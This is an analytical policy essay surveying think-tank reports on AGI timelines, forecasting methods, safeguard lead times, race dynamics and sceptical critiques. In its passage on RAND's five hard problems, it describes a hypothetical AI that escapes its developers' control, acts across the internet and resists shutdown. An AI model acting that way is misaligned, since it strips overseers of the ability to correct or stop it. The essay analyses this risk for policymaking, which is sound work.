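*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS paper by Egan, Michaels and Withers, made a similar case about advanced AI in general. It rejected policies "built solely on speculative fears", but also argued that waiting for complete evidence was inadequate, because effective safeguards take time to develop and AI was improving quickly. According to the paper, GPT-4 could complete software tasks that take a person five minutes, while GPT-5, two and a half years later, could complete tasks that take two hours and 17 minutes. The paper also warned that a disaster would turn the public against AI, as the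 accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had held back nuclear power.

They recommended that the government improve its ability to see what AI can do, change policy quickly and contain incidents. Many of their proposals are plans that officials would keep in reserve. The White House science office, for example, would work out how to make testing and information-sharing compulsory in case voluntary arrangements failed. Agencies would write contingency plans for specific AI emergencies and rehearse them with companies. Nearly all of this would help with the AI systems of 2025, so little of it would be wasted if AGI came late.

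A month later, a more alarmed piece from CNAS (2025) argued that nobody knows whether AGI is possible or whether humans could survive it, but that policymakers should still guard against the worst outcomes before it is too late. Taken alone, this reasoning could justify precautions against almost anything. Egan and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by choosing measures that would be useful anyway.

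### How long a safeguard takes to build

An example with invented numbers makes their point about time easier to judge. Suppose a safeguard takes three years to build, and officials put the chance of AGI at 20 per cent within three years, 28 per cent within four and 35 per cent within five.

| Work starts | Safeguard is ready | Chance that AGI comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Now | End of year 3 | 20% |
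| In one year | End of year 4 | 28% |
| In two years | End of year 5 | 35% |

Even if work starts now, there is a 20 per cent chance that the safeguard will be too late. It is tempting to treat that 20 per cent as the reason to hurry, but in those cases the safeguard isn't finished whether work starts now or next year. An immediate start helps only in the cases where AGI arrives during the fourth year, and these have a probability of 8 per cent. If $F(t)$ is the chance that AGI arrives by year $t$, and $b$ is the number of years needed for building, then a delay of $d$ years raises the chance that AGI comes first by

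$$F(b+d) - F(b).$$

People with very short timelines may therefore have less reason to begin a slow project. Someone who is certain that AGI will arrive within two years has no AGI-related reason to start a safeguard that takes three, and would do better with something cruder and faster. The three-year project appeals most to someone who thinks AGI is likely to arrive soon after it is finished. Whether an 8-point reduction in risk is worth paying for depends on the cost of the safeguard and the harm it would prevent.

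Officials who wait for a warning sign before starting work on a safeguard will finish in time only if the warning comes at least as far ahead of AGI as the safeguard takes to build. With one year's warning, a safeguard that takes three years would be two years late. Officials could shorten that delay by doing the cheap, slow parts, such as design, now. If design took one of the three years, the safeguard would then be only one year late.

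Lead times vary widely. New transmission lines take about ten years on average to plan, permit and build, according to a government review cited by the Institute for Progress (IFP). The lead time for verification technology is hard to predict, since by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on it. Cybersecurity is the clearest case in the IFP report. Anthropic's Claude Mythos was markedly better at hacking than earlier models, and IFP estimated in August 2026 that Chinese organisations could widely deploy an equally capable model by the end of the year, about four months later. The report's proposal for finding and patching flaws in open-source software would take three years.

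### Assuming AGI in order to study it

In CNAS's report, Stokes assumed that AGI was imminent or already existed, and used the history of international relations to speculate about what would follow. He wrote that he was making no technological judgment about whether or when AGI would emerge.

He first asked whether China is trying to build AGI, and found a "messy and still-developing mix" of approaches. AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it did not guide AI work in China as it does in Silicon Valley, and it might never do so. He then argued that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant. A government would have to use it for particular valuable tasks, at a cost that compared well with the alternatives, and sometimes this might not work.

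Stokes identified five ways in which AGI could shift the balance of power:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
- influence over the world's information;
- new military capabilities;
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, which could harm the country that built the system;
- political effects that follow from the other changes.

He traced the choices facing each government through four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one alone has it, and both have it. He warned that these phases might not be distinct if AGI arrived gradually or outsiders could not observe it.

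This method lets people who disagree about timelines discuss the consequences together. But it provides no probability, so officials can't use it to decide how much to spend or risk to be ready. That matters because some of Stokes's nine recommendations would be much harder to justify than others if AGI came late. Talking to China about AI, tracking the inputs to advanced systems and balancing near-term against long-term AI investments would all still make sense. Programmes to cushion the effects on society might too, if less capable AI disrupted jobs.

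Two other recommendations would be much less useful without AGI. Stokes wanted the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China built it first, and to run an exercise on when and how it might stop China from building it. At an online event, he said that agencies including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such an intervention, which could extend to military strikes on Chinese data centres. An exercise would cost little, but if Beijing found out about serious preparations for a strike, Stokes's assurance that AGI was only a stipulation would do little to reassure it.

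### RAND's five hard problems

Eighteen months earlier, RAND had given officials a way to discuss AGI without saying when it might arrive. Mitre and Predd published their paper on five hard national security problems in February 2025. A month later, Mitre (2025) summarised it for a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. He called AGI "plausible" and its pace "uncertain and hotly debated", then described what it might do.

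He began with wonder weapons, meaning decisive capabilities that AGI might suddenly give one country, such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not strike back. The first country to get one would have a lasting first-mover advantage, and the prospect of that advantage could speed up the race and upset the military balance in important regions.

AGI might also cause systemic shifts, meaning slower changes in what makes a country powerful. It could favour forces that hide over forces that search for them, or large numbers of weapons over precise ones. Mitre cited historical evidence that adopting a new technology well matters more than inventing it. A country preparing for systemic shifts would therefore want AI to spread through its armed forces, while one preparing for a wonder weapon might want to keep its best system secret.

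The problem of empowered nonexperts is that AGI could help people who want to cause mass harm but lack the skill. It could act as a "malicious mentor" that explains each step in making malware or another dangerous weapon. Mitre noted that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, but thought advances in related fields were making the practical work easier.

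With artificial entities, the danger comes from the AI system itself. A system skilled at programming might escape its developers' control and act across the internet in ways nobody intended. In the extreme case, it would resist being turned off because that would prevent it from achieving its objective.

Finally, the race for AGI could cause instability before anyone wins it. Governments might misjudge how close a rival is to AGI and start an arms build-up or a preventive attack. Mitre observed that beliefs about AGI's feasibility could matter as much as the technology. An executive's prediction could therefore add to the instability even if it was wrong.

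The list of five problems relies little on dates. A defence official can ask whether a strategy deals with empowered nonexperts without deciding when AGI will arrive, and Mitre offered the list as a "rubric" for judging the next National Defense Strategy. Some of the problems don't depend on full AGI either. AI models can already design working viral genomes, and the Institute for Progress pointed to recent incidents in which companies had struggled to control their models. Mitre's main example did involve timing. He asked what the government would do if, "in the next few years", a company could produce the equivalent of a million top programmers on demand.

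The list is less helpful for setting priorities. Mitre gave no probabilities. In a June 2025 talk summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), he stressed that easing one problem could make another worse. His practical advice in RAND's video of the testimony was more general. He recommended that officials learn what the technology can do, experiment with military uses, and plan for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough.

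### When readers take a premise for a forecast

A critic could object that these distinctions will be lost outside the reports, because busy officials can easily misremember "suppose AGI is imminent" as "experts say AGI is imminent". Something like this has happened in the press. The Epoch Times (2026) headlined its article on CNAS's reports *通用AI或很快出現 智庫籲美評估應對手段* ("General AI may appear soon; think tank urges US to assess responses"), although Stokes had declined to say whether AGI would appear soon. After Mitre testified that AGI "might" enable a wonder weapon, The Washington Times (2025) wrote that RAND was warning lawmakers to prepare for the sudden emergence of such weapons.

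These examples are milder than they first look. The Epoch Times kept the word "may", and CNAS had mentioned forecasts that AGI could emerge in the near to medium term. The Washington Times quoted Mitre's "might" a few lines later. The examples also show what journalists did with the reports, which is weak evidence about what officials did with them.

The objection is stronger when applied to actions. A government that prepares seriously for a race can create one, even if its planners consider AGI unlikely, because rivals respond to the preparations they see. Frelinger and Mueller argue that expecting an overwhelming, lasting first-mover advantage helps drive a dangerous race. A report that assumes such an advantage, even for the sake of argument, might strengthen that expectation.

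The institutes' writers took some precautions. Stokes stated his premise at the start, expressed scepticism about AGI's "most ardent boosters" and discussed the limits of each way AGI might confer power. He also denied that AGI would automatically bring dominance, which weakens the case for racing. Mitre used "might" in describing each of his problems, and Chorev and Predd addressed readers who doubted that AI would amount to much. But caveats are among the first things an aide cuts when reducing a long report to a page.

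A condition is harder to lose when it is part of the policy. Under the Institute for Progress (IFP) plan, the government would ask companies to redirect their research only after one of them crossed a set threshold, regardless of what officials remembered about the forecast. IFP's researchers wrote that they were not arguing that automation already justified this step. They did not propose actual thresholds, but they gave examples, such as an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, and wanted CAISI to draw up the guidelines.

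## How can officials be advised without naming a date?

A threshold like IFP's lets officials set a policy without predicting when a company will cross it. In their March 2026 review of forecasting, RAND's Sarma and colleagues took a similar approach to AGI policy in general. They suggested that officials ask how to prepare for "a range of possible AI futures" instead of asking when AGI will arrive.

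### How forecasters arrive at a date

Sarma and colleagues compared four methods. Surveys collect probabilities and dates from AI researchers. In one large survey, the median researcher gave a 50 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, compared with 2060 a year earlier. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus pool estimates from many people. The median Metaculus date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

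Compute-centric models start with a guess at how much computing power AGI would need, often based on the human brain, and calculate when developers will have that much. The most influential, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, gave a median arrival date of about 2050, while versions with newer trends give about 2030. Trend extrapolation projects a measured trend forward without reference to the brain. The best-known example is METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months.

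Each method has a serious weakness. When the survey asked about "full automation of labor" instead of high-level machine intelligence, the median date was 69 years later, in 2116. Forecasting platforms need criteria that a judge can check, so their target tends to be easier than AGI. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and a modest change in the estimate can move the forecast by decades. Extrapolating a trend cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because it has not arrived. The review therefore rates any particular year low for robustness, but treats the general movement towards earlier dates as a real signal.

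The survey's answers also date from 2023, though Sarma and colleagues called it the most recent large one as of early 2026. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a narrower question about when AI will complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. Answers like these can be checked within a few years, so they can start to build the track record that AGI forecasts lack.

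Readers could also mistake which milestone the 2047 date refers to. RAND's summary defines high-level machine intelligence as machines outperforming people at every task, but a later chapter uses a much less demanding definition, in which machines do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

Language models wrote the first draft of the review. RAND's researchers gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5 structured outlines, then checked every citation and revised the text through dozens of exchanges. They disclosed this process and the errors they had caught, including invented references and conflated concepts. The two definitions may be a similar error that they missed, though human authors make the same mistake. The models were also made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the companies whose expectations the review assesses. The researchers noticed no consistent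 bias in the errors but stayed alert to blind spots that the models might share.

The review treats investment as an indirect forecast, citing the more than $300 billion a year that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were spending on AI infrastructure. It warns that the biggest spenders also make some of the boldest predictions, so their spending doesn't independently confirm those predictions. Yet a later table rates capital investment "high" on a scale meant to reflect consistency and independence. An official who read only the table could count the companies' confidence twice, once as a prediction and once as spending.

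### Why the experts disagree

Sarma and colleagues sorted experts into three archetypes and divided one of them in two. In the table, "deep learning" means the family of methods behind today's AI models.

| Position | Central belief | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | Current methods, with more computing power and small improvements, will be enough | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
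| Paradigm-shift advocates, nearer end | Deep learning needs some targeted new ideas | Mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Paradigm-shift advocates, sceptical end | Deep learning has fundamental limits | 2050s or later |
| Economic sceptics | AI may improve quickly, but the economy will absorb it slowly | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

Amodei is the review's example of a scaling maximalist. Its main example of a paradigm-shift advocate is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who thinks language models lack a working model of the world.

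The biggest of the three disagreements between these positions is whether scaling will be enough to reach AGI. Sarma and colleagues thought the best evidence that it will be enough would be models from training runs costing $10 billion or more handling problems unlike any in their training. Higher scores on familiar tests would settle little, because both sides expect them.

Experts also disagree about diffusion, or how fast AGI would change the economy once it existed. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but American factories took two to four decades to get productivity gains from electricity. People can also misjudge the gains. In a METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they used early-2025 AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster.

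The remaining disagreement concerns takeoff, the speed of progress after AI reaches human level. If automated research greatly accelerates progress, the crucial advances could happen inside a laboratory before outsiders see any economic effect. If experiments, chips or new ideas remain scarce, a decade or more could separate automated research from superintelligence. CSET held an expert workshop on this question in July 2025. Its report set out the assumptions that divided the participants and the evidence that might help decide between them. This approach suits CSET's usual way of working, since an analyst given access could measure the share of research that AI performs.

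These distinctions explain why some forecasts that seem to conflict can both be true. If a computer scientist expects AGI to first exist by 2030 and an economist expects it to have no major effect on jobs until 2045, they are predicting different events.

### How long is a long timeline?

Officials who side with the cautious experts on AGI still have reason to start the slowest projects now. A new American transmission line takes about a decade, which is about as long as some of them expect AGI to take. Helen Toner of CSET wrote an essay in 2025 on how short "long" timelines had become, and the RAND review has examples. LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put AGI a decade away, and people took this as a cautious forecast.

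Toner's point works best for these slow projects, but differences of a few years still matter. The difference between 2027 and 2030 matters little for deciding whether to prepare, but a great deal for deciding what to build, since a safeguard that takes three years to build could be ready for the later date and not the earlier one. Sarma and colleagues came close to suggesting otherwise when they wrote that the difference was "of limited operational consequence".

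### Forecasts as scenarios

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's Law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. The semiconductor industry adopted it as a schedule, and companies worked to keep up because they expected their competitors to. An early AGI date can attract money and talent, which may bring AGI closer, while a late one can make investors or governments complacent. If officials slow development because of a prediction for 2028, and 2028 passes without AGI, it is hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong or the slowdown delayed AGI.

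The review recommends using forecasts as defence planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because the war is plausible and would be disastrous. Sarma and colleagues also wanted forecasters to answer conditional questions. It would help an official choosing a policy to know, for example, that the chance of an event falls from 20 per cent to 12 per cent with tighter security at the laboratories (both figures are invented). The 20 per cent figure alone does not help with that choice.

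This is close to Chorev and Predd's worst-case planning, but a set of scenarios also includes slow and disappointing futures. Sarma and colleagues did not develop the slowest scenario, a long stagnation in AI, in any detail.

### When preparing pays, and when it doesn't

The inequality $p \times L > C$ also shows why planners often do not need to agree on a probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preparing costs 1 and averts a loss of 20 if AGI arrives. Preparation is then worthwhile whenever the chance of AGI, $p$, is above 5 per cent, so an official who puts the chance at 10 per cent and one who puts it at 60 should make the same decision. If preparation would prevent only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 10 per cent.

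Sarma and colleagues also gave the case against this argument. Rules written for a speculative danger can burden start-ups more than large companies, hinder defensive uses of AI and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions they prevent. So the true cost of preparing may be well above 1.

The argument fails more badly when the preparation is itself dangerous. Suppose a government prepares by racing to build AGI before its rivals. The race costs 1 and, if AGI is near, averts a loss of 20 from coming second. But haste also brings a chance $r$ of a disaster costing 100, such as losing control of the system. The race pays only when

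$$p \times (20 - 100r) > 1.$$

If $r$ is 10 per cent, the threshold rises from 5 per cent to 10 per cent. If $r$ is 19 per cent or more, racing isn't worthwhile even when AGI is certain. A shorter timeline doesn't change this, because it makes the disaster more likely along with the benefit. The formula also understates the risks of racing, because it leaves out rivals' reactions, which could be dangerous even if AGI is decades away.

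RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the race to AGI. When Root added growing risks from misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology to the model, he found that they could create conditions for rivals to cooperate.

The figure of 20 for coming second is also disputable. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, an essay for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) assumed that slowing frontier research would improve safety and asked what the United States would lose by doing so. Parrack argued that America's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, which amounts to a lead of several years, while its lead in research is only a few months. If the United States slowed its research but kept deploying AI, it would keep the larger advantage.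 Officials who accept this argument should lower the 20, which weakens the case for racing.

### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller designed the AGI Rideout strategy for a government that wants to prepare without racing. Like Mazarr, they drew on the Cold War. If a country can ride out a nuclear attack and still respond, its leaders do not have to fire at the first ambiguous warning.

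Rideout applies this idea to AI in two ways. The United States would make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient, and would develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces as those forces changed. If a rival then seemed close to AGI, American leaders would have less reason to panic and attack. Frelinger and Mueller said the strategy is not meant to win the race or to slow progress.

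Most of this would still be useful if AGI arrives late, because data centres and power grids already face attack and armed forces will adopt AI long before anyone builds AGI. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for RAND, Jackson (2026) made the related argument that resilience and risk management belong at the centre of a competitive national strategy. Rideout is a weaker answer to those who think the main danger is the speed of development. It does not slow development, and surviving a rival's attack does not prevent an American laboratory from losing control of its own system.

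### Keeping seven strategies open

In a September 2026 paper, RAND made its most ambitious attempt to plan without a date. It recommended a "Freedom of Action" strategy, under which the United States would spend money now to keep its choices open on the way to superintelligence. According to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in his newsletter, *Import AI 473* (2026), RAND identified five uncertainties that should determine which strategy the country eventually follows.

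| Uncertainty | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI close to becoming too dangerous? | Buy time and build defences | The case for faster development is stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Building and deploying advanced AI looks better | Restrain it, suppress it or protect civilisation some other way |
| Can countries cooperate on restraint? | Cooperative strategies become possible | Restraint requires coercion |
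| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | Acting alone may make sense for a country that can stay ahead | Nobody can dictate terms to the world |
| Can technology controls suppress AI programmes? | A country can deter dangerous projects | Others can press ahead while it holds back |

RAND then described seven archetypal strategies, three of which aim at coexistence with advanced AI. Under Dominance, the United States leads and suppresses other programmes. Under Co-Development, the United States leads a consortium that includes China, pools computing power and shares governance. Preparedness relies on looser coordination, including voluntary commitments and incident reports, and on a society able to recover from accidents.

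Another three would prevent the technology or its dangers from taking hold. A Moratorium is a verifiable global halt above set thresholds. Under Deterrence, the United States halts its own most advanced work and uses all its power to prevent foreign programmes, destroying them if necessary. If everything else fails, Continuity of Society relies on scattered, self-sustaining settlements, hardened against AI-enabled threats, where some people could survive and still run their own lives. Acceleration, which forms a family of its own, relies on markets, competition and rapid trial and error to make AI safe.

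Freedom of Action proposes building things that several of these need. Clark listed work on AI safety and human agency, a security system that can monitor frontier AI and verify agreements, reformed national security agencies, and help for citizens and companies in adapting. The first two develop an argument that Predd and colleagues had made for RAND in March, that people can benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful agency alongside it, and that building such a society requires enough stability between rival powers.

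None of the five uncertainties includes a calendar year, but the first still involves timing. An official who must decide whether danger is close is making much the same judgment as a forecaster, but about harmful capabilities instead of AGI. This is an improvement because an evaluator can test whether a model helps someone attack a power grid, but cannot test whether it is AGI.

A government also cannot keep all seven strategies equally open. Moving towards Dominance makes it harder to persuade China to join a consortium, and the longer Acceleration continues, the more powerful systems a later moratorium would have to cover. Clark thought the United States was already mostly following Acceleration and spending too little on safety measures. If he is right, not choosing a strategy has the same effect as choosing Acceleration.

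A 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, offered a smaller framework based on three questions: whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or plateau for a long time, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is truly racing for the frontier. With two possible answers to each question, there are eight possible worlds, and officials can check a proposal against all of them. For example, spending heavily to reach a breakthrough a few months early makes more sense in worlds where rivals cannot easily copy it. A proposal's supporters would have to say which worlds they were assuming, so critics could dispute those assumptions.

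### Does this advice commit officials to anything?

A critic could say that advice which fits any timeline lets officials put off hard choices. Resilience and technical expertise are uncontroversial goals, so an agency could publish a strategy endorsing both, change nothing, and still claim to be ready for AGI in 2028 or 2048.

The criticism is justified for some no-regrets lists. One test of a measure is whether officials would fund it if they knew AGI was not coming for 30 years. They would readily fund expertise in testing AI, which governments already need, but not a plan to sabotage foreign data centres. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, written for RAND, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) rightly presented their own no-regret steps as only the "initial foundations" of a strategy, since the steps that everyone can accept are unlikely to include the most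 important ones.

Sarma and colleagues at RAND named no date, but they argued that security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines and respond as soon as a dangerous capability exists, before any company sells it. They recommended continued support for research and computing infrastructure regardless of the forecasts. In their view, job programmes can wait for measurable effects on employment, but legislators need to set up the funding and administration years ahead.

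The rest depends on reassessment triggers. When members of Congress met experts at the Federation of American Scientists' event, they discussed warning signs as well as no-regrets steps, and the two belong together: the steps cover what to do now, and the signs show when to do more. Sarma and colleagues suggested two triggers, either of which should make officials revise plans based on longer timelines. One is AI completing software projects of several weeks without help. The other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. (Whether AI has since met them is a question for later.)

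Both triggers are harder to use than they sound. The best model in METR's December 2025 results could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Reaching the 80-hour trigger, or two working weeks, would take four more doublings. That is 28 months at the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, but 16 months at one every four, so officials cannot be sure how long they have. For the other trigger, someone must decide whether "half" refers to tasks, hours or cost, and only the companies have the records.

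In a later chapter, Sarma and colleagues weakened their own proposal by cautioning against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. They pointed out that AI had already passed professional exams and outgrown tests designed to last for years, yet no single milestone had changed policy much. They concluded that the indicators' value lay in structuring discussion, "not in pre-committing to specific responses". But the same history supports the opposite conclusion, because governments may have ignored those milestones for lack of any commitment to act when they arrived.

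A trigger can require officials to make a decision without dictating what they decide. For example, Congress could give a named official 60 days after a government laboratory confirms the first trigger to publish revised assumptions and either fund the contingency plan or explain the refusal. The official could still judge that the result meant little, but would have to say so publicly.

Even a well-written trigger needs time to work. Sarma and colleagues conceded that on the shortest credible timelines, officials may have to make their biggest decisions before they have the evidence, and many of the preparations in their review would not be ready. For that case, they advised starting immediately on whatever can be finished quickly.

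## Which policy institutes call AGI claims hype, and how strong is their case?

Some researchers think officials should not plan around the shortest AGI timelines. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, is the bluntest and treats talk of imminent AGI as a sales pitch. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published a more detailed alternative view in an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Brookings has urged officials to deal with more immediate harms first. Even RAND, which runs AGI exercises for officials, has published technical reasons to doubt that language models will lead to AGI.

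These critics variously argue that AGI is too vague to serve as a goal, that current methods will not produce it, that the economy will absorb AI slowly, and that companies profit from predicting it. An official can accept any one of these arguments and reject the others. AI progress up to late 2026 has seriously weakened the argument about methods, but has weakened the arguments about adoption and profit much less.

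### Is AGI a coherent target?

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best case for doubting that AI will far surpass people, in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They object to diagrams that rank animals, people and superintelligent machines on a single scale of intelligence. They argue that policy should focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have far more power than their distant ancestors did, with much the same brains, because they have better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they compare it with people who are using AI. They doubt that machines will pull far ahead of those people except in tasks like chess, where speed is decisive.

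They also criticise the definition of AGI as a system that can do every economically valuable task. Once a machine does a task cheaply, the task loses most of its value and people move to work that machines can't yet do. So the list of valuable tasks changes as AI gets closer to completing it. In a May 2025 follow-up essay, listed in *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

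Other critics focus on the language. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* describes the term as an attempt to inspire awe, and contrasts it with a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system able to generate $100 billion in profit. That definition is at least measurable, but it would reflect sales as much as intelligence. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), traced the debate to 1990s science fiction and called it a scandal that this dream still shapes discussion. In September 2026, Donald Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, replied that such language misdirects public concern and derails lawmaking.

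Narayanan and Kapoor want officials to regulate AI sector by sector and to collect much better evidence about how people use it and how it fails. In 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind disagreed over whether AGI had already arrived. This gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, because it shows that AGI is at least not a milestone everyone can recognize.

The argument that "AGI" is an incoherent term is a good reason to write "AI that can do X" in policy documents instead, but it is no reason to expect X to come late. Officials prepare for pandemics even though experts argue about when an outbreak becomes one. People with short timelines can also drop the term and predict particular abilities, as Anthropic did in its letter to the White House. Narayanan and Kapoor, on the other side of the debate, also made specific predictions. They predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform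 trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Anyone can check those predictions without defining intelligence.

### Can current methods get there?

RAND's *Charting Multiple Courses to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) reviewed reasons to think that they can't. AEI's *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, summarised the main ones:

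- Language models are confident when they are wrong.
- They memorise instead of reasoning, and fail when someone rewords a simple problem.
- High-quality text for training is finite.
- The energy needed for ever-larger models is becoming too expensive.

RAND's researchers wanted the United States to hedge in its contest with China by backing not only AGI but also other technologies, such as brain-inspired computing and neural networks that incorporate the laws of physics.

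AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* said that some evidence showed AI improvements had recently slowed.

The specific limits Brookings described have held up poorly. Models kept improving quickly after it wrote, and the big technology companies kept paying for the energy. The claim about memorising is also hard to defend. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, which the models could not have seen in training. The agents did all the engineering without human help.

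The survey result has held up better, but it means less than AI Now suggests. A researcher who expects scaling alone to fail may still expect AGI soon if laboratories find other methods to add to it, and they have been adding some. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes researchers betting on world models, systems that learn how the world works by observing it. If this work succeeds, AGI could come sooner than it would through scaling alone.

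The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues also provides the best remaining technical argument against short timelines. Each agent had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to produce a paper. The scientists who had written the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) report in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and left more than half of one budget unspent. When their own automated reviews found problems, they mostly added caveats.

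Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that a machine had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that they are known for one side of this debate, and they recruited collaborators who did not all share their views, including staff of the UK's AI Security Institute and CSET's Helen Toner. The test predates GPT-6 Astra and later models, so it needs repeating, which Narayanan and Kapoor plan to do regularly.

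If AI remains poor at the open-ended part of research, a rule from computing called Amdahl's law limits how much it can speed up the whole. Suppose AI can speed up a share $f$ of the work by a factor of $s$. Then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

The tasks AI can't help with limit how much it can speed up research as a whole. If AI makes the tasks it can help with a hundred times faster, research goes about 2 times faster when those tasks are half of the work, 9 times faster when they are 90 per cent, and 50 times faster when they are 99 per cent.

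In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argued the opposite. It predicted that automation would expand each leading laboratory's effective workforce from thousands to hundreds of thousands, starting within a year or two. Adding AI workers of the same kind raises $s$, which hardly helps once the tasks they cannot do limit progress. But the foundation also expects these workers to get smarter every month, which would raise $f$. Narayanan and Kapoor can't rule this out, and wrote that AI progress could speed up dramatically if the remaining bottlenecks are easy to remove.

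### RAND on both sides

*Charting Multiple Courses* may surprise readers who know RAND mainly from Mitre and Predd's paper or the collection with Perry World House, both of which treat AGI as a serious enough prospect to plan for. Predd and colleagues explain that each invented crisis in RAND's Day After AGI exercises also serves as a signpost on the way to a future transformed by AI.

*Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Alkire and Ahmadi, 2025), another RAND report, described more than one technical future. Small AI systems would probably dominate if new algorithms could not get much from additional data. If algorithms kept improving and data stayed plentiful, ever-larger models would remain important. In December, RAND Europe (2025) and the Centre for Future Generations wrote that AGI had moved "from speculation to the centre of political and strategic debate".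 This statement about politics could be true even if every doubt in *Charting Multiple Courses* were correct.

Some of these positions are compatible. A government can prepare for AGI while funding alternatives to language models, and Mitre and Predd never claimed that scaling would succeed. But a reader who believes that language models mostly memorise will not believe that AGI is close unless they expect another method to work soon. RAND's researchers disagree about this, as other researchers do, so it is a poor summary to say that RAND thinks AGI is either near or hype. An official who wants to rely on either claim should ask which paper it came from.

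### How fast can the economy absorb AI?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make the most durable sceptical argument. They concede that technical progress is rapid, but they distinguish three stages: inventing better AI methods, developing useful products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limits. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect a transformation, but over decades.

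Their evidence comes from several technologies. Electricity was slow to raise productivity in American factories because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. A program learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because a crash does more harm than a lost game. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signals the tool used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

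Usage figures can also mislead. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan presented the argument at a World Bank conference, where he stressed in his slides the "big gap between models and products".

Narayanan and Kapoor connect the argument to national power by citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who showed that countries differ greatly in how well they spread innovations through their economies, and that this strongly affects their power and growth. Mazarr and Agachi at RAND make a similar argument. They think the United States is "on the cusp" of an AI revolution, but they expect national power to come from applying AI to thousands of tasks in business, government, education and the armed forces, and they warn that this may take longer than enthusiasts claim. They therefore want a strategy for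 the whole country, because leading in AI technology is only part of the problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor ask officials to promote AI adoption by training workers, opening up government data and clarifying the law. For example, American drone use grew rapidly after the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules in 2016. They recommend resilience against AI's dangers, meaning the capacity to limit harm and recover from it, through measures such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They oppose nonproliferation, which tries to restrict powerful AI to a few actors, because the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and a single leak could defeat the policy.

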